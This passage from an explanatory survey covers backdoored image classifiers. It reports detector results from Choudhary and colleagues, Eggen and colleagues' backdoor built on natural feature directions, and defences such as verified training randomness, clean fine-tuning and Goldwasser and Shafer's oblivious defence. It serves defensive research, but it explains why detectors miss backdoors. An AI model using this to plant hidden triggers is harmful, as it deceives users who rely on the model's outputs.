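The experiments covered three architectures and three image sets, with ten backdoored and ten noise-added models for each of the nine combinations. The backdoor worked on 61% to 99.6% of triggered images on average. Choudhary and colleagues tried three published detectors, all of which run the model and search for a trigger or for the change a trigger would cause inside the network. Adding up their results gives these totals:

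| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-added models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

The first two did no better than guessing. UNICORN seems to have detected something, though not reliably. The comparison included none of the spectral or weight-based tests from earlier sections.

Simply measuring accuracy might have worked better than all three tests. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the noise-added ResNet-18 models had an average accuracy of 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A tester with labelled images could therefore have identified most of these backdoored models by their accuracy alone. For vision transformers, the average drop in accuracy was at most 1.4 points. The theorem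 is about the limit of very wide layers, where such a difference could not persist, so the models in this experiment are evidently too small for the guarantee to apply.

### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by using directions that ordinary training creates. A classifier that distinguishes deer from horses must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activity leads from one class to the other. Their backdoor strengthens the response to a sparse version of such a direction. Their reference distribution is that of naturally trained weights. This is closer to what a real tester faces, but nobody can write the distribution down, so they conjecture that detection is infeasible in practice rather than prove it. They refer to a formal guarantee in their conclusion, but acknowledge in the limitations section that they lack a proof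 of white-box undetectability.

The hardness of sparse PCA does not apply here, because it depends on the direction being random and secret. A tester can estimate this direction from the network's own activity, as the paper acknowledges. Testing one known direction is far easier than searching all of them, as the example of a pattern below the outlier threshold showed. The tester must still decide how strong a response is normal, since honest training also produces outliers.

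A collection of clean models for the same task would help to answer that question. Eggen and colleagues assume that the tester has no clean model and cannot train one, so the conjecture does not cover detectors trained on many labelled models, such as those in the TrojAI competition.

The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes with ResNet-18 and vision transformers, using ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. In the backdoored models, the triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images, but many also worked in clean models. With the trigger, a backdoored vision transformer classified 95% of cars as trucks, and a clean one classified 91% as trucks. That trigger is mostly an ordinary adversarial example, so a detector had little to find. For one pair of blood cell types, by contrast, the backdoor raised the trigger's success rate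 from practically zero to 89%.

### Defences that do not need detection

The two white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues change only the random numbers that training starts from. A client can prevent this kind of backdoor by supplying those numbers and verifying that the company used them and followed the agreed algorithm. Existing methods for verifying a long computation require considerably more work from the company than the training itself, and they help only if the client knows which algorithm to ask for.

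Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor from a finished model. Choudhary and colleagues trained the affected layers for 20 more passes on a small clean data set. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 3% in ResNet-18 on SVHN but stayed above 99% in two of the three architectures on CIFAR-10. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

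Another approach is for the user to run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the results. This neutralizes any trigger that is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a way around this for some tasks, using an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with different values of u and taking the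 most common answer makes an error very unlikely. A false answer planted for one particular pair x and y hardly matters, because the program almost never receives that pair as input.

The same trick works for a classifier or predictor when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The user can then work out the answer for one input from the model's answers on random ones. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs seldom changes these answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also build an entire clean model from the suspect one for yes-or-no functions whose Fourier expansion has a few large terms, such as shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input variables. Both methods only need to run the model, so how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights doesn't matter.

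The conditions are restrictive, and they concern the task itself, which the attacker cannot influence. The paper proves that no such defence can work for every distribution of data, and it describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models. Recognizing objects in photographs is not close to a linear function of the pixels, and nobody has yet found a way to replace a photograph with several random ones whose labels together determine the original's label.
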